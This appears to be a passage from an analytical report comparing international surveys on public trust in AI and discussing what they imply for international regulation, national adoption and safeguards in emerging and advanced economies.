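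For its 2026 survey, which covers more countries, Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Lippert reported that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026) noted in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people there were also more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The United States was the third most pessimistic country on jobs, with 71% expecting fewer of them, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

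Pew uses the World Bank's income groups, which count Chile, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as high-income countries. The IMF classifies all six as emerging economies. Regrouping Gillespie's countries by the World Bank's categories at the time of her survey widens the trust gap only slightly, with averages of about 4.6 in the middle-income countries and 3.9 in the high-income ones. Pew's result therefore supports hers, although concern and trust are different.

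The results from Gallup's 2026 survey are harder to compare. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries. In 25 countries, a majority of those aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expected it to benefit their country. Excluding people unaware of AI removes a larger share of the population in poor countries than in rich ones. These counts also include many advanced economies where people are positive on balance. The high level of worry in western countries, which Diego-Rosell reported from the same survey, supports a gap more clearly.

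Differences in wording explain part of the contrast between Gallup's more positive totals and Pew's more negative ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Comparing countries within one survey is safer than comparing a Gallup percentage with a Pew one. In all five surveys, though, more Americans were negative than positive.

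Other polls from 2026 provide less evidence about the gap. In a June poll described by GZERO Media (2026), respondents in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, with the most negative views in the United States and Canada. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both, which fits the mix of optimism and worry in Gillespie's results.

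Stanford University's AI Index also shows more favourable opinions in some emerging economies. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), people in Indonesia and China agreed with positive statements about AI much more often than people in Japan. But Japanese respondents were among the least likely to agree across a list of statements that covered both nervousness and excitement, so their low agreement looks partly like a general tendency to agree less with survey statements. Another chart shows trust in AI and its use at work, with India and Nigeria highest on both. It closely resembles Gillespie's results and may well use her data, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

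The International Social Survey Programme, in which national research institutes ask the same questions, gives the least support to a simple division between emerging and advanced economies. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected between late 2022 and early 2026. It looked at worry that AI and other machines will take over many jobs, and at comfort with riding in a driverless car and with having an operation performed by a robot. The Philippines, an emerging economy, had the most negative answers to all three questions. About 82% of people there worried about jobs, compared with 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland.

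Finns have the lowest trust in AI in Gillespie's survey, but they are among the least worried about jobs. The Japanese have the second-lowest trust, but they are more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. A country's level of trust in AI is evidently a poor guide to how its people feel about a particular machine or risk.

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country. That small share doesn't rule out a gap as large as Gillespie's. The 18-point gap between her two groups is a large difference between populations, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether people trust AI.

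Other surveys, including some that do not rely on online panels, confirm the gap in attitudes reasonably well for broad questions about AI. Its size is much less certain. No other survey has used Gillespie's trust questions with probability samples in the same countries, and the six countries that contribute most to the gap she found are also those where her samples least resemble the population.

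## What the finding implies for governing AI across countries

Gillespie and colleagues argue that the public has given a mandate for AI regulation, including international law. They suggest that countries which adopt AI early and responsibly may gain an economic and strategic advantage. They also see lower trust in advanced economies as reasonable caution, which governments should not treat as a fault. The survey is fairly good evidence of a general wish for international rules, but much weaker evidence that emerging economies are pulling ahead.

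### A mandate for international rules

About four in five people in both emerging and advanced economies worry about the risks of AI, and the argument for a mandate to regulate AI starts from this shared concern. Worldwide, 70% say AI needs regulation and only 17% say it doesn't, while 43% think current rules are adequate. Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI. International law had the most support, ranging from 60% to 86% across countries.

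| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Respondents rated each option for regulating AI separately, so they could agree with all of them, and many evidently did. Almost equal shares want regulation by the AI industry and regulation by an independent body. The support for international law would be more informative if respondents had been made to choose between it and national law, or had been told that a treaty might limit what their own parliament could decide.

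India is the clearest exception to the mandate for regulation, as only 48% of people there say AI needs it. Majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE say there is already too much regulation. Across the emerging economies, 38% agree and 32% disagree, compared with 20% and 45% in the advanced economies.

Yet at least 60% of Indians agree that international law should regulate AI, so at least 12% of Indians hold that view without agreeing that AI needs regulation. The wording may explain part of this, because a statement that AI "should be regulated by" some body presupposes that it will be regulated. The statement also doesn't specify how strict the rules should be or what they are for. A Finn might imagine a treaty that bans dangerous uses, while an Indian might imagine common technical standards that help Indian companies sell abroad, or a guarantee that foreign companies won't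 cut India off. Both would agree with the statement but disagree over the text of an actual agreement.

Another problem for the argument is that 83% of people worldwide know of no law, regulation or government policy that applies to AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, only 5% know of one. People who don't know what rules exist are in a poor position to judge whether there are too many or too few. It seems right that they can still want protection, just as airline passengers can want safe planes without knowing the rules on aircraft maintenance, but this supports only the wish for some regulation, not for a particular amount.

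The survey may understate support for AI regulation in some emerging economies. 54% of people with high incomes say that AI needs regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of everyone else, and the online samples in countries like India probably include too many well-off people. In the 17 countries that both surveys covered, support was 71% in both 2022 and 2024. Support is higher for laws to stop the spread of AI-generated misinformation, which 88% want.

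### Whose rules people would accept

The largest powers will have the most influence over any international rules. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The median was 37% for the United States and 27% for China, which 60% did not trust. But Combs (2025), in *AI anxiety*, reported that people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States.

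China did better in 2026, when a median of 43% of people across seven middle-income countries trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International. China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of these places was in the 2025 survey, so the two sets of medians don't show that anyone changed their mind. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) presented the result as a general Chinese lead among 12 countries and regions. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, and its headline overstates the result, since median trust in China was below half even in the seven middle-income countries.

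These answers probably reflect people's general views of the three powers more than the powers' AI laws. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew Research Center, linked China's result to its rising popularity in many middle-income countries. Pew's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) also found a shift towards China and away from the United States across 20 countries. People are more divided over whether to trust Chinese technology. The Next Web reported on a poll in which China led on perceived AI capability but drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

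Many people would rather leave regulation to their own government. IT-Online reported that in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI. The figure was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but only 22% in Greece. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws partly on Gillespie's survey, likewise found the most trust in national governments in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. An Indian who supports international law on AI may therefore expect India to help write it, and might not accept law written by the EU or China.

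### What governments did in 2026

Clear majorities of the public in the United States, China, India and the EU countries support international law on AI, but the governments of these countries disagree much more than their publics do.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments on how to govern it. Neither can make binding rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. At the AI summit in New Delhi that month, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration that relies on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States rejects global governance of AI.

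The disagreement continued in September. In *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, Hendrix (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council the same week, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Gillespie's survey asked about AI in general or its ordinary uses, so the support it found for international law is weak evidence of what people would want done about the dangers Altman described.

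The American position conflicts most clearly with public opinion. India's is a closer match, because its government prefers voluntary measures and its people are unusually doubtful that AI needs regulation. China's government supports a larger role for the UN, which matches its public's answer at least in form. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the two governments are moving further apart, but nothing in the survey suggests that their publics pushed them to do so. Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) contrasts laws in the EU with pledges in the United States and tight control in China. Governments can probably ignore public opinion on this subject, since few people are likely to vote on the basis of AI treaties.

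### Adoption and national advantage

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that countries which speed up responsible adoption may gain a lasting advantage "if AI becomes a central driver" of productivity and innovation. In their online summary, they write "as" instead of "if", which implies that they expect AI to take on this role. They name the six high-trust emerging economies as particularly strong on adoption and trust, along with Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia.

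The argument depends on these countries actually using AI more, which data from technology companies contradict for India and Nigeria. It also depends on trust increasing adoption. Within countries, people who trust AI do use it more, but wary populations can evidently adopt it very quickly too. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees in the 17 countries who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% while trust fell. The largest increases in use at work were in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which ranks high on trust.

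For a country to gain from AI, adoption also has to raise productivity. The survey's evidence on this comes from employees' accounts of their own work. Almost half say AI has increased revenue-generating activity, but half also say they use it in place of working with colleagues. These answers don't measure a country's output. How much a country gains will also depend on its electricity supply, internet access and skills, and on whether companies reorganise their work around the new tools.

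Emerging economies may be most vulnerable in their access to the technology. Most employees who use AI at work rely on free public tools such as ChatGPT, and in most emerging economies a foreign company owns those tools and can raise the price or withdraw them. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility of restrictions on access. In January 2025, as their survey was ending, the US government issued a rule capping exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, none of them among the survey's 17 emerging economies. The next administration dropped the rule before it took effect, but the rule showed how easily one government could limit another country's use of AI. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, though a country still needs chips to run them.

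Countries have gained a great deal from technologies they didn't invent, and India can benefit from using an AI model well without building the best one. Adoption is therefore likely to bring gains, but it may not give a country an advantage over others, because they can buy the same tools.

### Caution and actual safeguards

Gillespie and colleagues describe the lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution", given how people there see the use of AI, the rules that govern it and their own limited knowledge. They warn against treating it as a deficit. They say trust should match how trustworthy AI systems are and rest on an accurate view of what AI can do, where it fails and what protects people from harm.

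Limited knowledge is an odd item on that list, because caution about something one doesn't understand may be sensible but isn't an informed judgement of the technology. Gillespie and colleagues also defend low trust in advanced economies as rational and high trust in emerging ones as more than blind optimism, although people in both often use the same products. Greater benefits could justify a Nigerian in relying on a chatbot that a German avoids, but they can't make the chatbot more accurate or secure. Yet people in emerging economies are also more likely to see AI systems as trustworthy, and unless the systems work better for them, at least one group must be misjudging the systems. If anything, many AI systems work worse in languages with less training data, such as Hausa or Yoruba.

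In Gillespie's model, trust depends heavily on whether people believe that safeguards are adequate, so a government that treats public trust as a target could raise it with an advertising campaign and leave the safeguards unchanged. Gillespie and colleagues write that high trust is not simply an end goal, but they also recommend ways to strengthen trust and acceptance, and officials may find those easier to act on. Safer targets would include error rates, the number of inspections, and how often people who are harmed get compensation. Trust could then rise or fall as people learn the results.

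Public perceptions of AI safeguards can differ greatly from the law, as they do in India and Germany. In India, 73% of people see current safeguards as adequate and 14% disagree, compared with 33% and 45% in Germany. Yet Germany has much more law on AI. The EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025 and has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027. German works councils also have a say over software that can monitor employees.

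India still appears to have no general AI law. In November 2025, its government published voluntary guidelines that rely on existing laws. Since February 2026, binding rules have required online platforms to label AI-generated content. India also passed a data protection act in 2023, but under the government's 2025 timetable, most of the act's duties for companies do not begin until 2027.

Indians were more likely than Germans to say they knew of a law or policy on AI (at least 27%, compared with under 17%). Some Indians may have been thinking of their country's national AI programme, which would count as a policy. On the questions that both surveys asked, the share of Germans who thought the rules adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, even though the EU passed the AI Act in between. Perhaps the long debate over the Act made people more aware of AI's dangers. Germans may also doubt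 that anyone will enforce the Act, and their government missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities responsible.

High trust in AI is riskier where safeguards are weak or the state rarely enforces them. People who believe the law already protects them have little reason to demand better protection, and may not check an AI system's advice on a loan or an illness. Confidence in AI can also drop quickly. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. A government whose AI plans depend on public trust could lose that trust within a few years.

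### Whose views are missing

The survey covers 47 of the UN's 193 member states. Only three are in Africa (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa), and the World Bank classes none of the 47 as low-income. The survey leaves out Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each have more than 100 million people, as well as Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines. The only Southeast Asian country included is Singapore, one of the richest in the world.

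These gaps matter more for the mandate argument than for the comparison of trust. Gillespie and colleagues can compare 17 emerging economies with 30 advanced ones without covering every country, but a claim about what the world's public wants from international law requires surveying the people that law would bind. Poor countries may have different priorities, such as affordable access, systems that work in local languages, or payment for the workers who label training data. The survey's questions on regulation cover none of these. People in the missing countries may also view AI less favourably than Indians or Nigerians do, as Filipinos' negative answers about automation suggest. Pew's 2026 survey reached Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and people there trusted China most to regulate AI, which nobody could have predicted from the European and American answers a year earlier.
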